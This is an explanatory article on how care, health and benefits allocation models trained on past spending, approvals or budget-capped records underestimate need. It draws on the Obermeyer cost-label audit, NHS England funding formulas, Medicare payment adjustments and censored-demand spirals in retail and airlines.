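# Underestimated need in care and benefits models trained on past spending and decisions

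## How allocation models learn what people need

Allocation models are statistical models that hospitals, care programs and benefits agencies use to share out scarce resources, such as a doctor's time, nursing shifts or hours of help at home. A model takes in facts about a person (age, diagnoses, answers on an assessment form) and returns a number, which staff or software use to make a decision. Developers build the model from records of past cases, fitting it so that, given the facts about each person, its output matches what followed as closely as possible. If a service was short of money or staff when it made those records, a well-fitted model can reproduce the effects of the shortage as if they were facts about the people.

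One of the three main jobs of allocation models is triage, or sorting people by urgency. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a triage model at three US emergency departments. It uses a patient's vital signs, main complaint, age and a few other details to estimate the chance of critical care (defined as intensive care or death in the hospital), emergency surgery, and admission. Software converts those chances into a recommended level from 1, the most urgent, to 5, and the triage nurse can accept the level or choose another.

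Acuity models estimate how much nursing a patient or ward needs. *Development of a Data-Based Method for Predicting Nursing Workload* (McMahon, Plate and colleagues, 2025) used about 11.2 million logged nursing activities from eight wards at the University Hospital Zürich to predict how many minutes of nursing each ward would need on a shift three days ahead.

Eligibility and budget models determine who gets support and how much. Japan's public long-term care insurance has used one since 2000. As Mikoshiba, Kawamura and colleagues (2025) explain in *Persistence and irreversibility of care-demanding status*, a local official fills in a 74-item assessment, and an algorithm based on a 1995 time study of care converts the answers into estimated care time. The algorithm and an expert committee then place the person in one of eight categories, from independent to the highest care level. This category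 sets the upper limit on the person's insured benefits, according to *Association between Tai Chi Yuttari Exercise and Longevity*, a study of older residents in one Japanese city.

### Labels and stand-ins

A model's label is the recorded quantity it learns to predict. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes labels as a "ground truth" that models learn to replicate. In Zürich the label was the minutes that nurses logged. The triage tool's labels are events in the hospital's records, such as an admission or an operation.

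Need here means the amount of care or support a person requires by a stated standard, whether or not anyone provides it. It differs from both past spending and past decisions, and databases seldom record it. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the "ideal target", which a model ought to predict, from the "actual target", which it does predict, and points out that "there is no one variable called 'future health needs.'" Developers therefore choose something related that their data does contain. A label used in place of need is a stand-in. The best-known example is medical spending, which US care-management software predicted in place of health needs. Developers' routine checks will not expose a bad stand-in, because they compare the model's output with the label, and a model can predict a poor label very accurately.

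McMahon and colleagues acknowledged that nurses in a hurry do not log everything they do, and that the number of nurses on a ward may itself affect how much work the log shows. They concluded that their models predict recorded workload, which may differ from the workload patients required. They assumed for the study that the two matched, but wanted someone to test that assumption before a hospital relied on it.

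### One person, several numbers

Ruth, an invented example, is 81 and lives alone after a stroke. A careful assessor, working to a written standard (washed and dressed every day, two cooked meals, out of the house twice a week), finds that she needs 20 hours of home care a week. Ruth asks for 16. The agency awards her 12, and because one of the shifts often goes unfilled, she receives 10. At $30 an hour, the agency spends $300 a week on her, half of what 20 hours would cost.

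Any of these figures could become a label. The last column below gives the gap between each label and Ruth's need, which is the error a model would make if it predicted that label perfectly.

| Quantity | Ruth's figure | Where it sits | Gap from need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | 20 hours | Usually nowhere | 0 |
| Demand | 16 hours | Application form | −4 hours |
| Approval | 12 hours | Award letter | −8 hours |
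| Use | 10 hours | Visit logs | −10 hours |
| Spending | $300 (10 hours) | Invoices | −10 hours |

People ask for less than they need because of stigma, distance, charges, off-putting procedures or not knowing that a service exists (Bradshaw, *A taxonomy of social need*, 1972). Regulators have also begun to look at whether people receive the services they are approved for. A 2024 US rule requires states to report each year what share of authorized hours people receive for several kinds of home care, and how long they wait for approved services to start (ILRU, *The Medicaid Access Rule*). California's Department of Developmental Services gives July 9, 2027 as the federal deadline for that reporting.

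National figures for demand and provision can also move in different directions. In England, new requests for council-funded social care were 8% higher in 2023/24 than in 2019/20, while the share of older people receiving council-funded long-term care fell over 20 years from 8.2% to 3.6%, according to CQC's *The state of health care and adult social care in England 2024/25*. The second figure counts only provision, so it does not by itself show a collapse in met need. The recent growth in requests also came mostly from working-age adults; relative to population, requests from older people rose by less than 1%. The government's *Adult social care activity report 2024 to 2025* puts requests from people new to social care at 2.02 million but warns that this count has known sources of both over- and underestimation.

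Ruth is an invented example in which every gap makes her need look smaller than it is. In real cases, a gap can also make need look larger. Bradshaw noted a common suspicion that some people ask for help they don't really need, and an agency can award more hours than a person needs.

### Signed error

Signed error is the model's estimate minus true need. It is negative when the model underestimates. For any one person it splits into two parts:

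estimate − need = (estimate − label) + (label − need)

Suppose Ruth needs 20 hours, the label in the training data is the 12 hours she was approved for, and a model trained on approvals gives her 11.5. The model's signed error is −8.5 hours, of which −0.5 is the difference between its prediction and the label, and −8 is the difference between the label and her need. Developers can compute the first part from their own files. To compute the second, they need a reference measure, meaning a measure of need obtained independently of the budget that shaped the label.

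The usual accuracy statistics cover only the first part, and many of them also ignore its direction. McMahon and colleagues reported a mean absolute error of 258.8 minutes per shift, compared with 345.1 for assuming that the workload would stay the same. That is a real improvement in forecasting the log, but the absolute error for a shift is the same whether the forecast is 200 minutes too high or 200 minutes too low.

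*Estimating Nurse Workload Using a Predictive Model From Routine Hospital Data* (Meredith, Saville and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a model's predictions were too high or too low. The model was trained on the judgments of ward nurses at one English hospital, who sorted patients into levels that each carry a staffing figure. On average, the predictions were only 0.002 of a full-time post per patient below the nurses' figures, which averaged 1.64. But the model tended to underestimate higher workloads, most of all in the surgical high care and renal transplant units, which were among the busiest. The researchers suspected that some nurses had placed patients in too high a level, which could help a ward get more staff. If so, the model underestimated need by less than the comparison with the nurses' figures suggests.

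Three faults are worth keeping apart. Random error scatters estimates above and below need, and the mistakes roughly cancel. Error that differs between groups leaves one set of people worse served than another with the same need. A general shortfall pushes everyone's estimate down. That last fault is a case of one-sided error, in which the average signed error lies well away from zero. A made-up example with four applicants, of whom Ruth and Dan live in the country and the others in town, gives each fault the same mean absolute error of 4 hours:

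| Applicant | Need | Random error | Country residents 8 hours short | Everyone 4 hours short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 16 | 20 | 16 | 12 |
| Ruth | 20 | 16 | 12 | 16 |
| Carl | 24 | 28 | 24 | 20 |
| Dan | 28 | 24 | 20 | 24 |
| Average signed error | | 0 | −4 | −4 |

A developer who looked only at absolute error could not tell these models apart. The average signed error distinguishes the first model from the other two, but telling those two apart requires calculating it separately for town and country. Comparing the groups only with each other would miss the error of the model in the last column, because it underestimates everyone's need equally.

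### Ranking people and setting amounts

How much harm each fault does depends on how the agency uses the scores. In ranking use, the agency uses them only to decide who comes first for a fixed supply. Suppose an agency has three places on a program and gives them to the people with the three highest scores. Dan, Carl and Ruth have the greatest need. The model that is 4 hours short for everyone still ranks those three highest, but the other two models both put Ann, who needs less, ahead of Ruth. As long as a higher need always produces a higher score, the scores rank people in order of need, however low they are.

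For ranking, differences between groups are the larger worry. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, treat allocation as two steps, a prediction followed by a rule for handing out places until capacity runs out. They simulated a model whose scores were more spread out for one group than for another, which can happen when the model has better information about that group. With room for only 1% of the population, a large majority of the places went to the group with the more spread-out scores.

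In amount use, the scores set how many hours, days or dollars each person gets, so the general shortfall reduces what people receive. The four applicants need 88 hours in total, but the last model awards 72. Each applicant loses 4 hours, which is a quarter of the care needed by Ann, who needs the least. Comparing the applicants with one another would not reveal the shortfall, because the model still ranks them in the right order.

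The two uses overlap in practice. With a fixed cutoff, the size of a score matters as well as its rank. If eligibility began at 15 hours, the same shortfall would make Ann ineligible. Bands work the same way. Japan's care level 1 covers 32 to 50 minutes of estimated care a day and level 2 covers 50 to 70, according to *Relationship between Dysphagia and Home Discharge among Older Patients Receiving Hospital Rehabilitation*. If the formula hypothetically ran 10% low, a person who needed 55 minutes would score 49.5 and drop to level 1. By contrast, an agency that divides a fixed budget in proportion to scores can still use a model that puts everyone at 60% of their need, because the shares stay the same, but it can't read those scores as hours. A ceiling on awards differs from a uniform cut because everyone above the ceiling gets the same award, even if their needs differ.

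### Whose standard

The estimate that Ruth needs 20 hours, used in the calculations above, depends on the assessor's standard. Under a lower standard that required keeping her safe, fed and clean but included no outings, the same assessor might have arrived at 11 hours. Ruth's award of 12 hours would then overstate her need by one hour.

Bradshaw's paper remains a good guide to choosing a definition of need. He distinguished normative need, which experts define against a desirable standard; felt need, which is what people say they want when asked; expressed need, which is what they go on to demand; and comparative need, which is the need of people who resemble a service's recipients but don't receive it. He argued that calling someone "in need" is a value judgment that the person's condition is incompatible with what a society values and ought to change. Experts disagree about these judgments,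 and their standards shift with how much money they think the problem deserves, so an expert assessment of need may still reflect the budget.

A model trained on past provision follows nearly the same logic as comparative need. It assigns Ruth what people with her characteristics received. Bradshaw had already warned that provision may not correspond to need, and that the question remains "supply at what level?" Even if area B gets more than area A, it may still get less than it needs.

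### Estimating need and rationing supply

An agency can honestly say that a client needs 20 hours of care and that it will pay for 12. The 20 is an estimate of need and the 12 is a rationing decision, and different people may properly be responsible for each. If the agency's files record only the 12 hours, a model trained on them has no separate measure of what the client needed.

English community care law separates a person's needs from the services an authority provides. In *R (on the application of KM) v Cambridgeshire County Council* (2012), decided under a 1970 disability statute, the UK Supreme Court set out the questions an authority must answer in order. The first is what the person's needs are, the second is whether it is necessary for the authority to arrange services to meet them, and the third is which services and how much of them. If the person takes a cash payment instead,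 the fourth is what the services would reasonably cost. An earlier ruling had let authorities weigh their own resources. Barristers at Garden Court Chambers read *KM* as indicating reasonably clearly that resources are relevant only to the second question, though the justices did not hear full argument on the point.

The facts also show that a gap between two figures doesn't establish which is right. KM was a profoundly disabled man of 26. The council's tool used average local funding for people with particular needs and, with a supplement for severe cases, produced a figure of about £85,000 a year. An independent social worker had estimated the cost of his support at about £157,000. The court found that the social worker had repeated the family's wishes uncritically, and that allowing for a reasonable amount of family help would have cut the council's indicative figure to about £46,000.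 It dismissed the appeal. It accepted that councils could lawfully use such tools to estimate a ball-park sum, provided that the links from needs to points and from points to costs are realistic and that the council then costs the actual services.

A prediction cannot determine how much care should be available. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) observe in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that agencies often use models to triage limited resources when more resources might serve the policy's goals better, and that a model can make cost-cutting that keeps resources scarce seem legitimate. A model trained on past awards adds another risk, because its output already reflects past rationing. If it predicts 12 hours for Ruth, an official who treats that as her need and applies the usual cut to 60% will award her 7.2 hours.

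## Spending used as the measure of need

Medical spending is a convenient stand-in for need. Insurers record it for every patient, it puts a hip operation and a year of insulin on one scale, and care for sicker people usually costs more. Developers can also use the data without cleaning it first, as the health policy researcher Ziad Obermeyer pointed out in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* (2019). But spending records cover only the care people received. If one group gets less care for the same illness, a model trained on spending will score its members as healthier than they are.

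Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), found this in commercial software that US hospitals and insurers use to choose patients for "high-risk care management". These programs give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so health systems try to give them to the patients who will benefit most, and they assume those are the patients with the greatest needs. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

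### The audit

The researchers worked with a large academic hospital, where patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically put forward for the program. For patients who scored above the 55th percentile, the primary care doctor received their details and considered whether the program would help. The main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. All were insured, about 71% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the public program that mainly covers people over 65.

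The software used one year of a patient's insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. Outside researchers rarely see a commercial model's inputs, outputs and label together. This team also had the patients' medical records, so they could compare each score with the patient's later spending and health. They measured health by the number of active chronic conditions and by test results such as blood pressure and blood sugar.

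Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia, and higher cholesterol.

To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated a version of the program without this gap. They replaced White patients above the cutoff with Black patients below it who had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. In the simulation, the Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. These figures are the percentage of selected patients who are Black, although the paper's abstract loosely describes them as the percentage of Black patients who receive extra help.

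### How a score can be right about cost and wrong about illness

The software worked well when judged on spending, the label it was trained to predict. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A developer who checked whether the score predicted spending equally well for both groups would have found little wrong.

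Let R be the score, C the next year's spending and H the number of chronic conditions. The audit found two things at once:

average C at a given R: roughly equal for Black and White patients

average H at a given R: higher for Black patients

A model can predict spending accurately for two groups and still underestimate need in one of them if the same illness leads to less spending in that group. If, hypothetically, each chronic condition led to $2,000 of care a year for White patients and $1,600 for Black patients, a prediction of $8,000 would be exactly right for a White patient with four conditions and for a Black patient with five. The two would get the same score, and a more accurate cost model would not separate them.

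Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated an average of $1,801 less spending a year than White patients, or $1,144 less after adjusting for the specific illnesses. Over the whole sample, Black patients cost about 12% more than White patients but had about 58% more active conditions. Leaving race out of the model did not help. Its inputs included the previous year's costs and procedures, so low spending in one year could lower a patient's score for the next.

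Obermeyer and colleagues could not say how much each possible cause contributed. Poorer patients find it harder to reach a doctor, even with insurance, because of transport, jobs and child care. The researchers also cited evidence of discrimination and mistrust, including a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when they saw a Black doctor.

The audit's measure of health is also imperfect because it counts only chronic conditions that have been diagnosed. If Black patients were also less likely to have their conditions diagnosed, the true gap in illness was wider than the audit found. The audit compares Black and White patients only with each other, so it can't show whether the scores also understated White patients' needs.

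### Choosing a different label

Predicting cost was a defensible choice. The program existed partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries judged ten widely used models of this type by how well they predicted cost. But the researchers argued that care management works mainly by preventing the crises that put people in the hospital, and that it increases spending on primary care and help at home. Labels other than cost might therefore suit such a program better.

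The researchers trained three new models on two thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the rest. The models excluded race and differed only in the label they were trained to predict. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up in the year. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

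| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the group. It made the model worse at finding expensive patients, but hardly any worse at finding those with avoidable costs, which are arguably the costs the program could reduce.

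Doctors' decisions affected the share of Black patients enrolled much less than the choice of label did. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the researchers could not statistically distinguish the two figures. Choosing those with the worst predicted health among patients with similar scores would have given 26.9%.

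The researchers then contacted the software's maker, which repeated the analysis on its national data on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. Black patients in that data had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758, which the paper reports as an 84% reduction in bias.

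The 84% figure measures how far one gap closed in one dataset. It does not mean that 84% of unmet need went away, or that more Black patients got a nurse. It may also slightly overstate how well the new label works. If the health part of the index relied on chronic conditions, as in the hospital trials, the researchers tested the model on something close to what they had trained it to predict. Even so, changing the label removed most of the gap without any special fairness technique, which is good evidence that the old label had caused most of it.

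### Funding formulas based on past use

Health economists had worked on a version of this problem for decades, because governments use formulas to divide health budgets between regions. England's first such formula, designed by a working party in 1976, used death rates to measure need (Barr, Kypridemos and colleagues, 2026, *Accounting for Needs in Geographical Health Care Resource Allocation*). Later formulas relied on the care people used. One from the University of York in the 1990s set the precedent for the next 20 years, according to REF's *Resources in the National Health Service (NHS)*, a case study for the UK's assessment of university research.

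Use of services is a poor guide to need where services are scarce, and the formulas' designers knew this. Gravelle, Sutton and colleagues explain the standard remedy in *Modelling supply and demand influences on the use of health care*. Use depends on both supply and demand, and need is an important part of demand. A model that accounts for supply can therefore identify the personal and social characteristics that affect demand, and researchers can then decide which of them reflect need.

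NHS England's *Technical guide to allocation formulae and convergence for 2026/27 allocations* (2025) describes how this works today. For hospital care, analysts priced every hospital stay, outpatient appointment and emergency visit that each registered patient had in 2018/19. They then fitted a model to those costs. Its inputs included age, earlier diagnoses and measures of deprivation, along with measures of supply such as travel time to hospitals, waiting times and numbers of beds. In simplified form:

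cost = a + b × characteristics + c × local supply

estimated need = a + b × characteristics + c × national average supply

Two towns might have equally ill residents, but one has a hospital and uses £1,100 of care per person, while the other is an hour's drive from the nearest hospital and uses £900. If the model correctly attributes the £200 difference to travel time, the second equation gives both towns a need of £1,000 per person, so the remote town doesn't lose money for having used less care.

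The method cannot correct a shortfall in care that is unrelated to local supply. If people with diabetes get too little care everywhere, the model will estimate a low cost for diabetes. *Accounting for unmet need in equitable healthcare resource allocation* (Barr, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly the same example and adds the opposite case, in which cancer patients get more care than they need and the formula gives cancer too much weight. An area with a lot of diabetes and little cancer would then get too little money for both reasons.

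If the formula underestimated need by the same proportion in every area, each area's share of the national budget, the total of which ministers set beforehand, would stay the same. NHS England states that the formula estimates each area's need relative to other areas, not its absolute level.

### Attempts to add unmet need back

English analysts have tried several corrections, one of which is to overrule results that look wrong. When the model finds that people from some ethnic minorities use less care than otherwise similar White people, analysts suspect unmet need and set that effect to zero. This stops the formula from lowering those groups' estimated need, but it doesn't add anything for care they may have missed. Barr and colleagues also note that nobody searches systematically for groups that underuse care.

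A larger correction reserves part of each budget for areas with high avoidable mortality, meaning deaths that prevention or timely treatment could have averted. The reserved share is 10.2% for most local health services, 15% for primary care and 5% for specialized services. NHS England's *Review of the health inequalities adjustment to the CCG funding formulae* (2022) dates the current form of this adjustment to 2013/14. The review recommended replacing the previous measure, all deaths under 75, with avoidable mortality, but found that both reflected mental health need poorly. The size of the adjustment is a matter of judgment, as NHS England's expert committee has repeatedly been unable to recommend a figure based on evidence. Barr and colleagues say there are no empirical grounds for thinking that unmet need has the same geographic pattern as early death.

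Their project proposes more direct corrections. One is to fit the model only on areas where spending follows patients' needs relatively closely, then apply it to the whole country. Dropping the quarter of areas where spending followed need least closely changed estimated hospital need by no more than about 2% for any group of areas with similar age and deprivation. The effect was larger in mental health, where estimated need rose by 4% to 6% in the most deprived areas and fell by 6% to 9% in the least deprived. Another correction is to add diagnoses from primary care, because the hospital formula counts only those in hospital records. In linked data on 12.8 million patients, 78% of diagnoses appeared only in primary care records.

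Counting unmet need may move money away from poorer places. In the project's work on undiagnosed illness, Barr and colleagues estimated how many people had any of 11 long-term conditions without a diagnosis, and added the cost of caring for them. The areas with the lowest overall need tended to have the largest proportion of it unmet, so a formula that included undiagnosed illness would shift money toward less deprived areas. The likely reason is that affluent people live longer, and both underdiagnosis and treatment costs increase with age in these estimates. Barr and colleagues call the estimates provisional, but they are a good reason to measure the direction of an error rather than assume it.

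### Changing the data before fitting the model

An alternative is to correct the spending records themselves. *Data transformations to improve the performance of health plan payment methods* (Bergquist, Layton and colleagues, 2019) proposed this for Medicare Advantage, in which the US government pays private insurers a set amount for each member. The amount depends on past spending on people with similar characteristics and diagnoses.

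Basing insurers' payments on past spending can create a feedback loop, because payments influence how much care insurers provide, and the resulting spending then determines future payments. In a deliberately extreme example, insurers lose money on cancer patients and restrict their care until each one costs only $1,000. A regulator who sets payments from those records will pay $1,000 for a cancer patient, and the insurers will have no reason to provide more care. Medicare weakens the loop by fitting its formula to spending in the traditional public program instead of the private plans, but the public program's records can also reflect shortfalls in care.

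To test their idea on a random sample of 1.5 million Medicare members, the researchers raised the recorded spending of everyone with a mental illness by 10%, fitted the usual payment formula to the altered data, and held total payments constant. Under the original formula, insurers received $1,026 less than actual spending for the average member who had both a mental illness and another major chronic condition. The change cut that loss to $257. It also increased the overpayment for people with only a mental illness from $415 to $748, and the underpayment for people with only heart disease from $101 to $214. The new formula explained 11.32% of the variation in individual spending, barely less than the original 11.38%.

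A second test shows why more detailed data does not always correct the underestimate. After adjustment for health, people in lower-income neighborhoods received $162 less care a year than people in higher-income ones. When the researchers added neighborhood income to the formula, the average payment for the lower-income group fell from $10,055 to $9,928, exactly what that group had cost, because the formula now reproduced the shortfall more closely. When they instead raised the group's recorded spending by 10%, the average payment rose to $10,080, only $25 above the original.

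The method's main weakness is that someone has to decide how much spending should have occurred. The researchers call their 10% figure arbitrary and acknowledge that the right level is often unknown. Their results for mental illness compare payments with actual spending, so they show that insurers would lose less money on these members, not that payments would match need. Because the total stays fixed, every increase for one group reduces the payments for others, and a regulator who believed that Medicare spent too little on everyone would need a bigger budget.

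### When spending overstates need

Spending can also exceed need. Before Medicare reformed doctors' fees in the early 1990s, the broad policy consensus was that it paid too much for many operations and too little for routine office visits. According to Bergquist and colleagues, this led to too many of some procedures and too little time with patients. A model trained on those records would have overstated the needs of people who had operations and understated the needs of people who mostly needed a doctor's time. Some European researchers therefore correct spending in the opposite direction from Bergquist and colleagues. They try to estimate "acceptable costs", which cover only necessary care delivered cost-effectively, and remove the rest before setting payments.

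Local supply can inflate spending as well. Barr and colleagues followed 57 million English patients from 2010 to 2018 and compared the same people's hospital costs in different places. Of these patients, 11% lived in more than one health area during the study. Living in the North West added £26 a year to a person's hospital costs, or 5.6% of the national average, which the researchers attribute to greater supply. Living in the South East reduced costs by £16. London's costs were 3.4% below average or 1.6% above it, depending on how the researchers treated years in which people used no hospital care. These comparisons are with the national average, so they do not prove that high use is wasteful. A region above the average may be meeting needs that other regions miss.

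Diagnoses can be inflated too. Where payment depends on how ill patients appear in the records, providers can gain by upcoding, or recording more diagnoses, or more serious ones, than a patient's condition justifies. McGuire, Zink and Rose (2020), in *Simplifying and Improving the Performance of Risk Adjustment Systems*, warn that formulas that require more data from insurers and providers can encourage both upcoding and unnecessary services. The Obermeyer audit's remedy, a count of chronic conditions, was a better label than cost in that hospital, but it could become less reliable if a provider's income came to depend on it.

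In the audit, White patients generated $1,801 more spending than equally ill Black patients, and had more inpatient surgery and specialist care. Some of that extra care may have been unnecessary. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from undertreatment of Black patients and how much from overtreatment of White patients, although the Black patients' poorly controlled blood pressure and diabetes suggest that undertreatment was at least part of it. The distinction hardly matters when the scores are used to rank patients, because Black patients rank too low either way. But an agency that used the scores to set budgets would need to know how much each contributed, because it would correct for undertreatment by raising Black patients' figures and for overtreatment by lowering White patients' figures.

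### Practice in 2025 and 2026

England still measures health need mainly by past use. NHS England's two changes to its formula for 2026/27 concerned the finance costs of privately funded hospital buildings and the service group in which long-term continuing care is counted. The hospital model still uses costs from 2018/19. A new prescriptions model, introduced for 2025/26, is based on individual patients instead of whole medical practices. This makes it more precise about who received medicine, but does not improve its estimate of who needed medicine and did not get it. The shares reserved for unmet need and health inequalities did not change. NHS England had already set allocations up to 2028/29 when Barr and colleagues published their full set of proposed corrections in spring 2026.

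The same approach is used outside health care. The UK government's *Technical Annex on the Foundation Formula*, which covers funding for local councils in England, uses a regression on expenditure to determine areas' shares of need.

In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues and the maker of the US software they audited said they hoped to include better measures of health in a future version. The audit did not name the product or the company, so patients and outside researchers cannot easily tell whether a particular hospital's software now uses a different label. Scientific American asked eight of the largest US health insurers about the findings that year, and all declined to comment.

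## Records cut off by a budget

Spending can understate need when one group gets less care than another for the same illness. A budget can also distort records more simply, by stopping them at a fixed level. Take an agency that never pays for more than 20 hours of home care a week. Someone who needs 12 hours has 12 on file, but people who need 25, 30 and 40 hours all have 20. If N is need, c is the ceiling and Y is recorded provision, then

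Y = min(N, c)

The file records whichever number is smaller. Statisticians call such records censored. The formula assumes that everyone applies and that everyone whose need is below the ceiling gets exactly what they need. Neither is true of real services, but these simplifications isolate the effect of the ceiling.

Suppose people's needs run evenly from 0 to 40 hours, so that true average need is 20, and the ceiling is also 20. Half the people need less than 20 hours, and their files average 10. The other half all have 20 on file. The recorded average is

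½ × 10 + ½ × 20 = 15 hours

An agency that treated the hours in its files as the hours people need would underestimate need by an average of 5 hours per person, a quarter of the true figure. But the shortfall is very uneven. The last column below gives the signed error, relative to true need, of a model that predicts the recorded hours perfectly.

| Need | On file | Signed error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
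| 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 25 | 20 | −5 |
| 30 | 20 | −10 |
| 40 | 20 | −20 |

The model's estimate is correct for half the applicants. For the other half, it is too low by 10 hours on average, and by 20 hours for the person with the greatest need. Everyone in this second half gets the same estimate of 20 hours, so the model can't rank the person who needs 40 hours ahead of the person who needs 21.

### Why more records do not help

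In this example, the average of a random sample of 100 files would usually fall within about 1.3 hours of 15, and the average of 10,000 files within 0.13 hours. The larger sample would make the agency more confident in an average that is still wrong. Knowing more about each person doesn't help either, because even a model with perfect information would predict hours limited by the ceiling rather than the hours people need.

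Very different populations can produce identical records. In three hypothetical towns with a 20-hour cap on care, half the clients have needs spread evenly from 0 to 20 hours, and the towns differ only in the needs of the other half.

| Town | Needs of the other half | True average | Recorded average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All exactly 21 hours | 15.5 | 15 |
| B | Evenly from 20 to 40 | 20 | 15 |
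| C | Evenly from 20 to 80 | 30 | 15 |

Town B is the original example. Nobody could work out from the files alone which town they came from.

Shops have the same problem, since sales match demand only until the shelf is empty. *Information Limits of Multistage Inventory Control* (2026) proves that a planner who sees only capped sales cannot reduce the worst-case error below a fixed minimum, however many records there are. The proof compares a case where demand always equals the ceiling with one where it always equals the highest possible level. With a ceiling of 20 and a maximum of 40, every record in both cases is 20, so any single estimate must be off by at least 10 in one of them. This minimum applies to the worst case across all possible patterns of demand, and a planner with outside knowledge of demand above the ceiling could do better.

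Adding a few uncapped records to capped data can greatly improve estimates. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (Kumar and Mouchtaki, 2026) studied the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method that spreads each capped record's weight across higher values seen elsewhere in the data. With capped records alone, its performance stopped improving after a few dozen observations. Replacing one of 50 capped records with an uncapped one cut the worst-case loss from its mistakes by about 23.5%, and replacing five cut it by about 61%. A care agency could do the equivalent by assessing a few people's needs in full, without regard to the budget.

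Ceilings that vary can also help. If another office had a ceiling of 30 hours, its files would show needs between 20 and 30 hours. But that works only if the two offices have similar clients. In *The Data Debt of Stockouts*, Chen, Jin and Qin (2026) examine what happens when a manager orders more stock because of a forecast that never enters the records, so that the days with full shelves are unusual. In their opening example, daily demand for an item is either zero or one. The records show zero demand on 20% of days and demand for one on another 20%. On the remaining 60%, the shelf was empty from the start, so demand is hidden. If the odds of zero demand on the hidden days could be up to 11 times higher or lower than on the visible days, the true share of days with zero demand lies anywhere between 25% and 75%. The two extremes call for opposite stocking decisions. Chen, Jin and Qin call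 the loss from this ambiguity "data debt", and it remains however many records the shop collects. A care manager would create the same problem by getting a higher ceiling for clients known to be struggling without recording why.

### A ceiling based on last year's average

So far the ceiling has stayed at 20. Now suppose that each year the agency sets it at the previous year's recorded average. With needs running evenly from 0 to 40, the recorded average under any ceiling c up to 40 is

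recorded average = c − c²/80

A ceiling of 20 gives 15, which becomes the next ceiling, and so on.

| Year | Ceiling | Recorded average | Average signed error | People at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 15 | −5 | 50% |
| 2 | 15 | 12.2 | −7.8 | 63% |
| 3 | 12.2 | 10.3 | −9.7 | 70% |
| 4 | 10.3 | 9.0 | −11.0 | 74% |

Nobody's need has changed, yet the ceiling keeps falling toward zero. After ten updates it is 5.2 hours.

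The usual accuracy statistics would improve as the ceiling falls. For a crude model that predicts the recorded average for everyone, mean absolute error against the files drops from 5.6 hours in the first year to 2.0 in the fourth, because the lower ceiling brings the recorded hours closer together. Over the same period, the model's average shortfall against need more than doubles.

The spiral depends on the assumption that the agency uses each recorded average as the next ceiling. If the agency leaves the ceiling at 20, the shortfall stays at 5 hours however often it retrains the model. The ceiling also stays at 20 if the agency sets each one a third above the recorded average. If it sets each ceiling at one and a half times the average, the ceiling rises to about 26.7.

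A budget could also lead a model to underestimate need in a less obvious way. Suppose a tool gives each person the average past award of people with similar answers on a form, and nobody can get more. People who need less than the average use less, people who need more get only the average, and the next average for that group is lower. Whether a real budget tool does this depends on its rules, particularly on how easily people can get more than the calculated amount.

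### Empty shelves and full flights

Airlines have known about such spirals for decades. Eren and Maglaras (2010) illustrate the error behind them in *A maximum entropy joint demand estimation and capacity control policy*. An airline reserves 50 seats for passengers who pay the higher fare and sells all 50. Demand was at least 50, but a forecaster who records it as exactly 50 will underestimate it.

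Pedregal and Trapero (2024), in *Censored Data Forecasting*, simulated a year in which a shop used a forecasting program to set each day's stock from past sales. Whenever the shop sold out, the program treated the capped sales as demand and ordered too little, which made further sellouts more likely. Stock levels deteriorated steadily. Pedregal and Trapero call this unrealistic because any real manager would notice and correct the forecasts. Managers at a care agency may do so too, although an empty shelf is easier to notice than a client who needs more hours than the file shows.

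The best-known analysis is *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006). An airline uses past full-fare sales to decide how many seats to hold back for full-fare passengers. Some passengers would pay full fare if they had to, but buy a cheap ticket when they can. If the airline releases more cheap seats, these passengers switch, full-fare sales fall, and the airline concludes that fewer people want full-fare tickets. It then holds back fewer seats for the next flight.

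An earlier conference paper by the same researchers, Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), gives a numerical example. The plane has 100 seats, a cheap ticket costs 70% of the full fare, and the best policy is to hold back 95 seats. The airline wrongly believes that every passenger wants only one kind of ticket. If it applied that belief once, without updating, it would hold back 70. When it instead started at 100 and updated after every flight, the number fell toward the worst possible value in all ten simulated runs, so learning from data led to worse decisions than the mistaken belief alone would have.

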